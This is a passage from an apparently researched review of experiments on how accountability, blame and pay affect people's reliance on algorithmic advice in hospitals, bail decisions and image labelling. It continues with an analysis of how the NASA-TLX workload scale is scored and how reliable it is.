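| Patients the player treated | 79.6 | 82.6 | 0.003 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 | 0.012 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 | 0.337 |

The accountable players shared about 50 per cent more than the others. The agent treated 4.75 more patients and the players treated three fewer, so the two hospitals together treated 1.75 more. Because there were so few players, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this gain is wide, from about two fewer patients to five more. Accountability clearly changed how the work was divided, but it may not have increased the total number of patients treated.

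León and colleagues report that accountable players also took longer to make decisions. Wilkins did not analyse speed in his thesis, but he warned that slower reactions might explain why accountable players treated fewer patients. Figures from the unaccountable group give this idea some support. If sharing alone explained the difference between the groups, each member of staff given away would have reduced a player's score by about 0.65 patients (3 divided by 4.65). The number of staff shared by unaccountable players had a standard deviation of 5.33, which would have produced a standard deviation of about 3.4 in their scores, but the actual figure was 1.57. Sharing therefore seems to have reduced their scores by less than 0.65 patients per member of staff, and slowness may account for some of the difference between the groups. This check is rough, because the players who shared most may also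 have been the most skilful.

Wilkins takes the extra sharing as a sign that accountable players cared more about the whole system and were willing to put the agent's needs ahead of their own. They may also have chosen a strategy they could defend. The instructions set the goal of treating as many patients as possible, and an interviewer might well ask why a player with idle nurses had left the other hospital's patients waiting. Or players may have hoped to gain from sharing, because the agent returned favours. Their own scores fell, so if that was their aim, sharing did not work well.

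The hard-drive story that Wilkins told the comparison group also complicates this, because a player who thinks nobody will ever see the results has little reason to care about anything except the score on the screen. Wilkins suggests that showing scores and calling the task a game may have motivated players in ways he had not intended. The 4.65 extra staff could therefore reflect generosity in the group that expected an interview, selfishness in the group that thought nothing counted, or both. The players' ratings do not help to separate these explanations, since the two groups felt about equally prepared to justify their decisions and reported similar workloads.

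### Correcting for eleven tests

Wilkins compared the groups on eleven measures and counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if accountability had no effect. In that case, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and eleven independent tests have about a 43 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of at least one.

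The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0045 for eleven tests. The differences in staff shared (p = 0.002) and in the player's own score (p = 0.003) remain significant, but the difference in the agent's score (p = 0.012) does not. The other eight comparisons were not significant even before the correction, with p-values from 0.27 to 0.833.

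León and colleagues also compared decision times, bringing the number of tests to at least twelve. With twelve tests, the significance threshold falls to about 0.0042, and the same two results still pass.

The agent's higher score may still be real. The Bonferroni correction is strict when measures are related, and these are closely related because an agent with more staff can treat more patients. It would be odd if players gave away 50% more staff and the agent gained nothing. But the size of that gain is uncertain, and so is any claim that accountability improved the agent's performance.

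### Sharing resources is different from delegating decisions

Accountable players in this experiment gave the agent more staff, but they did not let it make any of their decisions. The agent never advised them on which patient to treat, and players assigned every room in their own hospital themselves. The result therefore does not show that accountability makes people hand more decisions to a machine.

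Delegating would mean letting the agent assign the player's rooms or accepting its suggestions about them. An accountable player might be generous with staff and still refuse to delegate. The longer decision times may reflect closer personal attention to the game, although they may also just reflect anxiety.

In the hospital game, handing work to the machine was also an active choice that the player would have to justify. Following advice is often passive, since an overseer can do it by not looking at anything else. The game is therefore of little use to employers whose staff approve or reject a machine's recommendations. Experiments and court records on advice are more relevant to them.

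### Selling a house and reporting its value

Accountants distinguish operating decisions, such as whether to sell an asset, from reporting decisions, such as what value to give it in a document for outsiders. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that reporting carries more accountability because others are likely to review and question the figures. They used this difference to study how pressure to justify a judgement affects people's use of algorithms.

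Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs, a description and the prices of similar properties. Some were deciding whether to sell it, and others were reporting its value on an application for a small business loan. Participants then received an estimate from either an experienced estate agent or a property website's algorithm, and could revise their own. Some also learned the adviser's usual accuracy, which was high but not perfect.

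Aghazadeh and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the adviser's figure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says $300,000, is advised $340,000 and settles on $320,000 has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

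Among participants who did not learn the accuracy rate, those reporting a value relied on the algorithm more than those deciding whether to sell. This fits the prediction that accountable people follow a machine because its advice is easy to cite. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not specifically predicted this result, but they suspected that people value an algorithm's objectivity when others will read their figures. In a supplementary experiment, people told to aim for objectivity when making a report had a stronger preference for the algorithm over the human than people told to aim for accuracy.

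When people were deciding whether to sell, learning the accuracy rate increased their reliance on both the estate agent and the algorithm. When they were reporting, it still increased reliance on the estate agent but had much less effect on reliance on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues explain that people under pressure to justify themselves examine information more critically, and that a rate below 100 per cent reminds them that the algorithm makes mistakes. Their explanation draws on earlier research in which people forgave human errors more readily than algorithmic ones.

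Accountability may push people towards an algorithm they consider neutral, and make them warier of it once they have evidence of its faults. A recruiter might readily cite "the system's objective ranking" to justify a decision, but hesitate to do so after her employer publishes the system's error rate, because an auditor could then ask why she trusted it.

However, the experiment did not manipulate accountability directly. Nobody told the participants they would have to explain their estimates, and the two situations differed in other ways. A loan applicant may want the house to look valuable, whereas an owner who overestimates its value might turn down a good offer. Weight of advice also measures only how much people rely on an adviser, so moving all the way to a bad estimate gives the same score as moving all the way to a good one.

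### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Judges deciding on bail face real consequences, since someone they release may commit another crime. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a policy change in Kentucky that added recommendations to an algorithm's predictions without changing the predictions. Judges could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Money bail requires defendants to pay before they can leave jail, so not setting it is more lenient.

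The recommendation contained no new prediction, so it should have changed nothing if judges only use algorithms to predict what defendants will do. But if judges also worry about blame, it could have made leniency safer for them, because they could share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation when a released defendant was arrested again.

Albright compared defendants who became eligible for the lenient recommendation with high-risk defendants, who did not. She also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* gives the moderate range as 6 to 13 and the high range as 14 to 24. Defendants scoring 13 and 14 are very similar, but after June 2011 only those scoring 13 came with a recommendation for leniency. The risk label also changes at the cut-off,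 so Albright measured how much the gap between the two sides grew after the policy began.

Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50 per cent after the change. The policy also required judges to consider the risk predictions, which may explain part of this rise. Albright estimated that judges had already used the predictions in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among cases near the cut-off. An earlier version of the paper by Albright (2024) put this effect at 50 per cent, a figure that Ozer and colleagues quote.

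As a further check, she looked at people facing minor charges who had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges hardly need an algorithm to see that these people are low-risk. The share of lenient decisions in this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, which is strong evidence that judges responded to something other than the prediction.

It is less certain that the judges were responding to a fear of blame. Albright inferred this from her model and did not measure how accountable judges felt. Judges might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for official policy, or because they took it as a sign that the state considered moderate risk acceptable. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, which is more cautious than the 2025 version, Albright says only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost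 of certain decisions".

Testing the blame explanation would require accountability to vary while the recommendation stayed the same, and judicial elections come close to meeting that condition. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct rates changed little, so the researchers concluded that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

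This is good evidence that accountability to voters affects what judges do with a recommendation, because the timing of an election has nothing to do with any particular defendant, but it is weaker evidence that judges defer to the machine. Judges who want to look tough before an election will detain more people, and so will agree more often with advice to detain even if they ignore the algorithm. If they were deferring to it, they would also be more likely to follow its advice to release people. The Kentucky judges became more lenient when the advice was lenient, which a wish to look tough cannot explain, but their accountability had not changed.

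### Whether following the machine protects the decision-maker

An accountable judge has a reason to use an algorithm to deflect blame only if she thinks it will work. Ozer and colleagues tested whether it does by asking members of the public to read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then causes another accident and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others she had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison him. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal").

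The first study combined two samples of the US population, of 923 and 1,842 people. The judge who followed the algorithm received slightly more blame than the judge who decided alone, by 9 per cent of the scale, although under Surden's argument she should have received less. The judge who rejected the algorithm's advice received about 6 per cent more blame than the judge who decided alone. People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but did not blame the judge any less as a result.

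Ozer and colleagues warn against making much of these small increases, which were no longer significant in a second study with about 1,400 people. The failure to find any protection is more important. People also blamed the judge about as much whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer.

The second study suggests why citing the algorithm does not help. Some respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up her duty to use her own judgement, and they blamed her more. People who generally trusted experts blamed a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice more than people who distrusted experts did. A judge might therefore be wise to follow the algorithm if she answers to a panel of engineers, but might gain nothing by it if she answers to a sceptical public. This fits Tetlock's theory that people adapt to the audience they expect.

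The scenarios covered only one kind of mistake, in which the judge released someone who then did harm. They also concerned public opinion, but a hospital's lawyers or a recruiter's manager might accept "I followed the system" more readily than the public does. Judges could also defer to algorithms because they expect protection, even if they are wrong to expect it.

People may even assign more responsibility to a human who works with a machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. In some experiments participants imagined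 themselves on the team, and in others they judged someone else.

Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how responsible the human was, or in the all-human team, how responsible one particular human was. The averages were:

| Experiment and situation | Paired with AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self, discrimination | 47.81 | 40.81 |
| 2. Another person, falsified financial information | 64.59 | 51.42 |
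| 2. Another person, filing error | 64.96 | 53.83 |
| 3. Self, loans that clients could not repay | 58.85 | 48.49 |
| 4. Another person, discrimination | 64.10 | 55.08 |
| 4. Self, discrimination | 55.64 | 45.30 |

Participants assigned more responsibility to the human paired with AI every time, by between 7 and about 13 points, even when that meant taking responsibility themselves. (For falsified information, a summary table gives 65.59 instead of 64.59, but the experiment's overall estimate fits the lower figure.) Answers varied more for the AI teams than for the human ones, so people seem to disagree about how to share responsibility with a machine.

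Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI system as having little autonomy, since it works within limits set by others. In the second experiment, the perceived difference in autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect (5.33 of 12.15 points). But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted the rating to match their verdict. In the fourth experiment, participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

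It may be reasonable to expect more of a person working with software than of the software, because she can usually question it and can be disciplined or retrained afterwards. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is consistent with this, since people felt much less responsible when the system left them only one option. It is therefore debatable whether participants had no good reason to favour either side and should have split responsibility equally, as Nyilasy and colleagues say.

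These were imagined situations in a single industry, and the researchers had not preregistered their plans. The stories did not show anyone following or rejecting a recommendation, so the results do not show what happens to someone who defers. They do support part of Elish's argument about moral crumple zones, because observers gave the human more responsibility without knowing who had caused the harm. A recruiter who expects the software to be blamed for a bad decision may well be wrong.

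### Paying people to think for themselves

An employer could also try to influence reliance with money. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a simple model of why someone would accept an AI system's answer. Suppose that the AI has a probability P_AI of being right and the person has a probability P_H of being right if she works the problem out. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working it out costs effort λ. She does better by accepting the AI's answer whenever

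P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

For example, if she would be right 80 per cent of the time, a correct answer earns 6 points, a mistake loses 4 and the effort of deciding for herself counts as a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.8 − 1/10, or 70 per cent. She does better overall by accepting an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, although she would be more accurate herself. She can over-rely on the AI in this way without misunderstanding it.

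Holstein and colleagues do not include accountability in the model, but extending it shows how both of the opposed predictions could be true, depending on which mistakes attract an extra penalty. If a reviewer adds 5 points to the penalty only for mistakes that the overseer makes after setting the AI's answer aside, this adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to her average penalty when she works out the answer herself. The threshold falls to 60 per cent, so she hands more to the machine. If the reviewer instead adds the 5 points only for mistakes that she makes by accepting the AI's answer, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, which is her own accuracy. She then hands less to the machine, because she accepts its answer only when it is at least as likely as she is to be right.

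To test whether money could change reliance, Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to identify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and then chose either to accept the answer or to pick one of 16 categories themselves. There were 60 people in each of three groups:

- One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it.
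- Another earned 3 pence for a correct answer and a further 3 pence if they had worked it out themselves.
- The last group also earned 3 pence for a correct answer, with a further 6 pence for working it out themselves, but only on images where the AI was not confident.

People paid only for accuracy accepted the AI's answer without trying the image themselves 50.5 per cent of the time. A bonus for independent work cut this to 13.0 per cent when it applied to every image and 19.9 per cent when it was targeted. Paying for accuracy alone was therefore not enough to stop people relying heavily on the AI.

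Some participants only appeared to work independently. They could read the AI's answer, choose to work on the image themselves and then enter the same answer to collect the bonus. Those offered a bonus on every image gave matching answers 45.4 per cent of the time, compared with 17.3 per cent for those paid only for accuracy. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants admitted to copying the AI's answer for the money.

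The effects on overall accuracy were small. People were right 64.3 per cent of the time when paid only for accuracy, 63.2 per cent with the bonus on every image and 65.3 per cent with the targeted bonus. On images where humans usually do better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent, which would be a useful gain if it is real.

Holstein and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant, but there is reason to doubt this. The overall gain from the targeted bonus was 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a gain of that size would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. Significance requires about 2. They gave more weight to participants with more reliable scores, which seems to have made the sample count as far larger than it was. By the same calculation, the gain on images where humans do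 better would give about 1.4, which is not significant either. The drop in reliance would give more than 7, so it would still be significant.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They completed an average of 23.63 images, compared with 25.35 for those paid only for accuracy, and reported a higher mental load. The accountable players in the hospital game also took longer over their decisions, so extra care may slow people down whether an employer encourages it with a bonus or with accountability.

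None of these groups expected to explain their answers, so the experiment cannot show whether accountability works better or worse than money. An employer can target payment precisely at the cases where human judgement is most useful, but someone has to know the right answer, which was easy for labelled images and would be hard for job applicants. A reviewer can ask the recruiter for her reasons without knowing which applicant was best, and can notice if her only reason is the ranking.

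### A trial that is still under way

In a registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) plan to have participants forecast product demand with the help of an AI tool. Some will learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors and others that a separate analytics team is. The researchers will measure weight of advice and forecast accuracy, and participants can earn a bonus for accurate forecasts. The two opposed predictions apply here because people who must answer for the tool's errors could either check it more or decide that it is safer to leave it alone.

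The trial has not reported any results. Its registry entry, last updated in April 2026, lists it as ongoing, with an end date of December 2027. The researchers state in the entry that they set out their plan before collecting data, but they date the start of the intervention to January 2026, more than two months before they registered the trial. They will need to explain this when they publish, because registration guards against changing a plan to suit the results only if it happens before data collection.

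About 400 people are due to take part in the first experiment. A second, with another 400, divides accountability into three parts: who bears the blame for errors, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Separating blame from monitoring would help explain results like those of the hospital game, where the interview and the recording changed together. Neither experiment appears to include a group that must explain its forecasts to someone, so the effect of expecting an interview would still need a separate test.

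## How NASA-TLX measures workload and whether its scores can be trusted

Accountable players in Wilkins's hospital game gave away more staff and seem to have taken longer over their decisions, yet they reported about the same workload as the other players. Either the extra care added very little workload or the ratings failed to detect the increase. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how people rate workload and how small a difference the ratings can detect. Researchers mostly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX).

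### Six ratings and fifteen choices

Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. They started with ten possible factors, which people had rated in 16 experiments on tasks ranging from simple mental exercises to simulated flight. They dropped fatigue because people seemed to regard it as separate from workload, and stress because it overlapped with nearly every other factor. They also merged mental and physical effort into one scale, a decision they call arbitrary.

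People rate each of the six remaining scales by marking a line that runs from 0 to 100. Five lines run from low to high, but the performance line runs from good to poor, so a person who is pleased with her work gives a low number. Hart and Staveland chose this direction because better performance usually goes with lower workload.

People also say which scales mattered most. They see all 15 possible pairs of scales, and for each pair choose the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times a person chooses it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is

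weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

The formula divides by 15 because the weights always add up to 15. A shorter version, Raw TLX, leaves out the 15 choices and averages the six ratings.

Suppose a recruiter has spent an afternoon checking a computer's ranking of job applicants, and gives these answers:

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
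| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching the task required | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | How successful she thinks she was (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed she felt | 30 | 2 | 60 |
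| Total | | 260 | 15 | 810 |

Her weighted score is 810 / 15 = 54, and her Raw TLX is 260 / 6 = 43.3. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which has no effect on the weighted score but gets a sixth of the weight in the raw one. Without it, her raw score would be 50, the average of the other five ratings.

The reversed performance scale can cause large errors. If the recruiter thinks she did very well, she should mark about 10. If she reads the line like the others and marks 90, her Raw TLX rises by 13.3 points. Hart and Staveland thought this confusion was a particular risk when people give ratings aloud.

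Real changes can also cancel out in the overall score. Suppose the recruiter tries harder the next day and is happier with the result, so her effort rating rises from 60 to 75 and her performance rating falls from 40 to 25. Her Raw TLX is still 43.3, and with the same weights as before, her weighted score rises by only two points. This matters for research on accountability because accountability could plausibly make people both try harder and feel that they did better.

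### What the scale can detect

The best argument for NASA-TLX is that it is quick, needs no sensors, and does not interfere with the work, since people can complete it after the task. In Hart and Staveland's tests, people took less than a minute to give the six ratings and no more than two minutes to make the 15 choices. Asking people also makes sense because workload is partly an experience. Hart and Staveland note that people who feel overloaded may rush or drop tasks even when the work is objectively light.

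The first large test had only six participants, all men, who did 13 kinds of task many times. In one task, a simulation of supervisory control, the average workload rating rose from 47 for the easiest version to 73 for the hardest, while the average performance score fell from 700 to 200. Across the different types of task, the six ratings accounted for between 78 and 90 per cent of the variation in a separate rating of overall workload. This agreement is good, but both sets of ratings came from the same people judging the same tasks.

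In another study, people rated three tasks and then rated them again four weeks later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83, which suggests that people use the scales fairly consistently. However, ratings on a computer averaged seven points higher than ratings on paper, so a researcher who compared one group using a computer with another using paper could easily find a difference in workload that did not exist.

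The six men in Hart and Staveland's study rated both easy and hard versions of each task, so they could compare the two. Most accountability experiments use separate groups, so each person experiences only one condition and has to judge it against whatever comes to mind. Differences between individuals then hide much of the effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, which is typical of the studies described below, an experiment with 20 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points. Detecting a five-point difference with the same probability would take about 125 people in each group.

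Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and concluded that the scale had been reliably sensitive to the changes experimenters cared about. This conclusion is not independent, because Hart helped create the scale and did not choose the studies at random. She also acknowledged that when ratings do not change, it is almost impossible to tell whether the scale failed to detect a difference or there was none.

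The scale also doesn't show when workload is too high. Hart thought researchers were a long way from agreeing on such a limit, because people judge each task relative to others they have done. An easy task can feel even easier just after a hard one. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42. By that standard, the recruiter's afternoon would be ordinary. They also mention two samples of people who scored 12.0 and 14.8 even though they only had to wait. These figures give some idea of what a score means, but 43 could be comfortable for one recruiter and too much for another.

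### Whether the weights help

Hart and Staveland introduced weights because people mean different things by workload. One person may be thinking of time pressure and another of effort, so their overall ratings of the same task vary. NASA reported in the manual for the computer version that the combined scores varied substantially less between people than ratings on a single workload scale. But according to Babaei and colleagues, a later analysis found that this improvement came from averaging several ratings, not from weighting them.

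By 2006, Hart had found 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores. Raw scores were more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so she wrote that "you can take your pick". The meaning of the weights is also unsettled. Hart and Staveland wanted people to set the weights with a particular task in mind, but Hart later described them as reflecting each person's definition of workload, recorded at the start of a study.

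The 15 choices also have a logical flaw, which *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) explains. If a person chooses consistently, one scale wins all five of its comparisons, the next wins four, and so on down to zero, so the weights must be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Any other set means that the person contradicted herself. The recruiter's weights of 4, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 2 could arise if she chose effort over mental demand, mental demand over time pressure, and time pressure over effort. She may have found some scales equally important, but the procedure doesn't allow ties.

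A person who answers consistently always gives one scale a weight of zero, which removes it from her score even if she thinks it mattered a little. No scale can count for more than a third of the total, even if one source of workload is much larger than the others.

Virtanen and colleagues compared the original weights with two alternatives. In the Swing method, a person gives the most important scale 100 points and the others fewer, with equal points for scales that matter equally. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the person makes the same 15 comparisons as in the original method but also rates how much more important one scale is than the other, from 1 for equal to 9 for an extreme difference. Twenty F/A-18 fighter pilots used all three methods before a simulated air combat exercise, and 16 of them rated their workload after a total of 715 missions.

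The average score was 50.3 with the original weights, 49.9 with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, 47.0 with Swing and 43.0 for Raw TLX. All the differences were statistically significant. Readers who compare a raw score from one study with a weighted score from another could therefore mistake a difference in scoring method for a difference in workload. The choice of method matters less within a single study, because everyone's score is calculated the same way.

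Virtanen and colleagues show convincingly that the original procedure can misrepresent what people think, but they did not compare any of the scores with an outside measure such as heart rate, so their study does not establish that their alternatives measure workload more accurately.

A follow-up study helps explain the gap between raw and weighted scores. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) analysed 711 missions, apparently from the same exercises. The simulators required little physical work, and pilots gave physical demand an average rating of only 13.7. The averages for the other five scales ranged from 41.1 to 54.7, with a mean of 48.8, so physical demand accounts for most of the difference between the raw score of 43.0 and the weighted score of 50.3. Low physical demand probably also pulls down Raw TLX scores whenever people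 rate desk work.

Mansikka and Virtanen wanted to know whether pilots could answer fewer questions. The average of the five scales other than physical demand ranked the missions almost exactly as all six did, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.83 when they used only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration. They recommend these three scales when time is short.

Some of this agreement is inevitable, because the shortened scores use the same ratings as the full one. The correlation shows how closely the shortened scores match the full score, but not whether they measure workload. The three-scale version would also be a poor choice for studying accountability, because it omits effort, the rating that extra care seems most likely to change. In the pilots' data, effort ratings correlated mainly with performance ratings, while mental demand, temporal demand and frustration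 formed a separate cluster, so a single average may combine two different things.

In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) defend the full procedure. They asked people to answer a question about a chart, rate that task with NASA-TLX, and then use NASA-TLX again to rate filling in the first questionnaire. For the first rating, ten people used Raw TLX and seven used the full version. The median time was 156 seconds for the full version and 81 for Raw TLX, and the median frustration ratings were 70 and 40. Three others used a full version that showed all 15 pairs on a single page, which seemed to be quicker and less annoying.

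Among the seven people who used the full version, the chart task's average weighted score was 65.3 and its average raw score was 51.8. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo think this suggests that the weights add personal information that Raw TLX loses. But people may give more weight to the scales they rate highly, which would raise the weighted score without adding much information. Hart and Staveland found this pattern for time pressure and frustration. Seven people are too few to tell which explanation is right, and 14 of the 34 people who started the survey did not finish it.

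### Whether the ratings can be averaged at all

A more basic objection to both versions is that, although a rating of 80 means more than 60 and 60 means more than 40, nobody knows whether the two steps are equal. Ratings that show only order are called ordinal, and those with equal steps are interval. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, analysed the six scales and concluded that an individual's ratings are ordinal. Analysts who study whole populations can treat them as interval in most situations. But Bolton and colleagues found both ways of combining the ratings into one score meaningless, and recommend analysing the six scales separately.

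A conclusion is "meaningless" in the technical sense used here if it depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose an employee rates two tasks on mental demand and frustration only. She gives screening applications 20 and 80, and phoning referees 45 and 50. Screening has the higher average, at 50 compared with 47.5. If her ratings show only order, she could just as well have written 60 instead of 80, because 60 is still the highest of the four numbers. The average for screening would then fall to 40, and phoning would become the task with the higher workload.

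Even if the steps within each scale were equal, ten points of frustration may not represent the same amount of workload as ten points of mental demand. If the employee halved both of her frustration ratings, the steps would still be equal, but the averages would become 30 for screening and 35 for phoning, which again reverses the result. This may be why Bolton and colleagues still reject the combined score for populations.

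Hart and Staveland had answered this objection 35 years earlier. They conceded that their numbers "may not have provided even interval data", but found that the ratings had acceptably low variability, covered most of the scale and changed reliably when the task changed. On this view, the score's usefulness justifies it. Hart adds that the scales often rise and fall together because, in her opinion, they all measure some aspect of the same thing.

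This defence works for many comparisons but not all. If a person rates one task higher than another on every scale, its average is higher too, and renumbering the scales cannot reverse that as long as the order of the ratings is preserved. The objection matters when some ratings rise and others fall, as with the recruiter who works harder and feels that she performed better. Whether her workload has gone up then depends on how many points of performance are worth one point of effort, and we can't really work that out from Raw TLX or from her 15 choices.

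Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting all six ratings, but six independent tests have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo consider this a reason to keep the combined score. The Bonferroni correction would also reduce the risk of false alarms, but the study would need more participants. Researchers who expect accountability to increase effort could more simply say so in advance and treat the effort rating as their main result.

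### Popularity and quality

De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, argues that the scale became dominant mainly because it was already well known, an example of the Matthew effect. He tracked how often writers named different workload questionnaires over the years. Mentions of NASA-TLX rose sharply, while many other questionnaires soon disappeared from the literature. He found no sign that researchers had gradually corrected and improved the scale.

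De Winter also suggests that researchers should stop asking whether workload really exists in people's heads and treat it as a tool for prediction. This would weaken the objection to averaging, since a score can be useful even if its units are arbitrary. The scale would then have to predict something, which is a demanding test. A published reply objected that he had reached this solution by taking an extreme position on measurement, and called some of his conclusions interesting but premature.

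NASA-TLX's wide use does not show why researchers chose it, since a good questionnaire would also spread. But Babaei and colleagues found that many researchers use it carelessly, which one would not expect if they had chosen it for its quality. They found 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, that measured mental workload. All but two used NASA-TLX. In a random sample of 75 papers, researchers used 22 different terms for what the scale measured, including "difficulty" and "cognitive load". They reported using Raw TLX in only 14 papers and the weighted version in two, so readers of the others have to guess which version was used. In 14 papers, they described altered scales, such as ones with seven points.

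The HRI Scale Database, which checks questionnaires against 13 guidelines for developing a scale, gives the original 1986 NASA-TLX manual a rating of 38 per cent. One of the faults it lists is that the manual reports no measure of reliability, but Hart and Staveland supplied one two years later.

### An experiment in which the ratings did not rise

Babaei and colleagues also tested the scale themselves. Participants typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn on the screen, and participants pressed the bar when the group they wanted was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard version. Each person did only one version, twice.

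People needed an average of 11.81 steps of the moving light per character in the hard version and 5.64 in the easy one. Yet the average Raw TLX score was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.19). The researchers conclude that the scale may not be sensitive enough for this kind of task.

The sample of 98 was large for this field, so a lack of participants probably does not explain the result. If about half the participants did each version, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 11 points lower in the hard version to three points higher. The hard version is therefore unlikely to have greatly increased rated workload.

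It is less clear whether the hard version took more work. At one second per step, 5.64 steps take 5.6 seconds, and at half a second per step, 11.81 steps take 5.9 seconds. People must therefore have typed at nearly the same speed in both versions, about two words a minute. Those with the faster light may often have let a group of letters go by and caught it the next time round, which would add steps without adding much effort. If so, the ratings may have been right.

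People dropping out could also have affected the result. Of the 188 people who began the experiment, 100 completed it. If those who found the fast version hardest were more likely to give up, the people who remained would have given it lower ratings.

The experiment's other results also give reason to doubt the scale. Raw TLX scores correlated only weakly with typing speed (-0.23), so they would be of little use for predicting performance. They also correlated weakly (0.23) with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, a newer workload questionnaire that asks how heavily a task used 17 separate capacities, such as short-term memory and recognising spoken words. Neither questionnaire detected a difference between the two versions of the task, so the weak correlation does not show which one measured workload poorly.

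Babaei and colleagues rightly say that one experiment cannot invalidate a scale, but theirs is a useful warning about experiments on accountability. Most of these also give each participant only one condition, with nothing to compare it with. Two groups in such an experiment may therefore report similar workloads even if their actual workloads differ.

### What to report beside the ratings

NASA-TLX results are much easier to interpret when researchers publish all six ratings and say whether the total is raw or weighted. Babaei and colleagues also ask researchers to state what they mean by workload, why they are measuring it, whether they changed the scales and how participants answered (on paper or on a screen, for example).

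They could also measure workload without asking about it, for example by adding a small secondary task. While checking applications, the recruiter might press a pedal whenever she hears a tone. If she responds more slowly or misses more tones than usual, the main job is probably leaving her less spare capacity. But the result depends on which mental resource the extra task uses. According to multiple resource theory, which Babaei and colleagues describe, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same resource. A driver can follow spoken directions more easily than written ones because driving already occupies her eyes. Similarly, a recruiter overloaded with reading might still notice every tone.

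Response time on the main task is easier to record, since the software can log how long each decision takes, but it is harder to interpret. A recruiter may take longer because the decision is difficult, or because she is reading more of the file or double-checking her answer. If she has no deadline, working slowly might even make the job feel easier.

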